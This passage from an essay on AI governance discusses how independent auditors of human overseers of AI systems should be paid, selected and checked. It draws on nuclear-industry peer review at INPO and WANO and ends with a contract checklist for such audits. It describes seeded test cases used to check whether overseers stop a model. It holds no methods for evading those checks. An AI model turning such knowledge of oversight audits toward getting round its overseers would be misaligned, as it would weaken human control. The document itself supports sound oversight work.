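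The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, repeated readings or the bonus. It also took place in a badly corrupted market. Audit firms in other countries and industries may have more to lose from a false report, and nothing suggests that TÜV SÜD or the AI evaluators invent results. The measurements were also simpler to check, because a second engineer could take a reading from the same chimney. Two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an overseer should have stopped a model.

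Audits of oversight should be repeatable wherever possible. Suppose an audit firm grades overseers' answers to 300 seeded cases, and a second firm regrades a random 60 of them without seeing the first firm's grades. If the first firm had passed 15 wrong answers, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of missing all of them, so a firm that expects this check has little to gain by grading leniently.

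Random assignment and pooled money are harder to arrange when only a few organisations can do the work, but five robotaxi companies could pay into one fund and let its administrator pick an auditor at random. Public licensing of evaluators, which California adopted in September 2026, wouldn't be enough by itself, because a company that can choose among licensed evaluators can still choose the most lenient one. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes licensing, warned in CNBC's report that evaluators who depend on the laboratories for revenue might start "rubber-stamping".

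### Peer review among nuclear operators

Nuclear operators instead have people who do the same job inspect one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After Chernobyl, operators from around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989.

In a peer review, a team made up mostly of experienced staff from other plants visits for two or three weeks. The visitors watch control-room shifts, maintenance and training, and compare what they see with agreed standards of good performance. They discuss their observations with the plant's staff as they go, then give the managers a list of strengths and areas to improve. On a follow-up visit, reviewers check what has changed.

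Practitioners can see things a general auditor would miss. A control-room supervisor from another plant knows what a proper handover sounds like and can tell when two operators are staging one for the visitors. Staff may also be more open with someone who has made the same mistakes. The visitors also take ideas back to their own plants, which doesn't happen in an ordinary audit.

The industry keeps most of the results confidential, hoping that people will be frank. The sociologist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why operators take the reviews seriously anyway. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company has an interest in the others' competence. INPO told chief executives, in front of their peers, how their plants compared with others. Its ratings also affect what American plants pay for insurance.

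Peer pressure doesn't always work. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had correctly criticised the plant for years, but its managers didn't fix the problems, and INPO had no power to close it. INPO finally took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Operators who review each other also share their profession's assumptions, and may excuse each other's faults because they will be reviewed in turn.

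Robotaxi companies could copy the method fairly easily. Three senior assistants from Zoox could spend a week watching how Aurora's crew handles handovers, breaks and escalations, without seeing any driving software. Reviews between direct competitors would need firmer limits, and AI laboratories would find such reviews hardest, since they already worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. Hospitals have an easier choice because they can exchange visits with hospitals in other cities that use the same scan-reading tool. Every visited organisation should publish the number of serious findings and how many it has fixed, even if the findings stay private.

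### A checklist for the contract

Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports three obstacles that Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, named at a workshop that year: auditors lack protection against retaliation, audits have few common standards, and little happens to an organisation that ignores the results. A contract can partly make up for all three. The audit need not be expensive. A hospital with ten overseers can't host six evaluators for four months, but two outsiders could interview the whole team and run seeded tests within a week.

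- *Who pays.* An industry fund or a committee of the board should pay a fixed fee, agreed in advance, that doesn't depend on the result. If the evaluator works for free, the contract should still list what the organisation provides, such as computing or office space.
- *Who selects.* Someone outside the team's chain of command should choose the evaluator, by lot if several are qualified. The organisation may reject a person only for security reasons or a conflict of interest, and has to put the reason in writing.
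- *Private staff interviews.* The evaluator chooses whom to interview, no manager attends, and any employee can ask for a conversation. In a small team the evaluator should interview everyone, so that the schedule doesn't reveal who complained. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, the contract should also state what employees may share and promise that nobody will lose their job for sharing it.
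- *Access.* The evaluator draws its own random samples from the logs, including cases that nobody escalated, and may run seeded tests without warning. It keeps a list of every request that the organisation refused and publishes the list with the report.
- *Publication.* The report comes out by a fixed date. The organisation can correct factual errors beforehand but can't approve or delay the conclusions.
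- *Redaction.* The contract lists the permitted grounds, such as personal data, trade secrets and weaknesses that remain open to attack. The report marks each redaction and says whether a conclusion depends on it. A board committee receives the full text.
- *Follow-up.* The organisation answers each finding within 30 days with a fix, a date or a reason for refusing. The evaluator returns after six months and repeats the tests with new cases.
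- *Limits on other business.* The evaluator declares all income that it or its parent company receives from the organisation, and doesn't sell the organisation's products. Takeover talks count as well: thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Individual evaluators should wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they have assessed.
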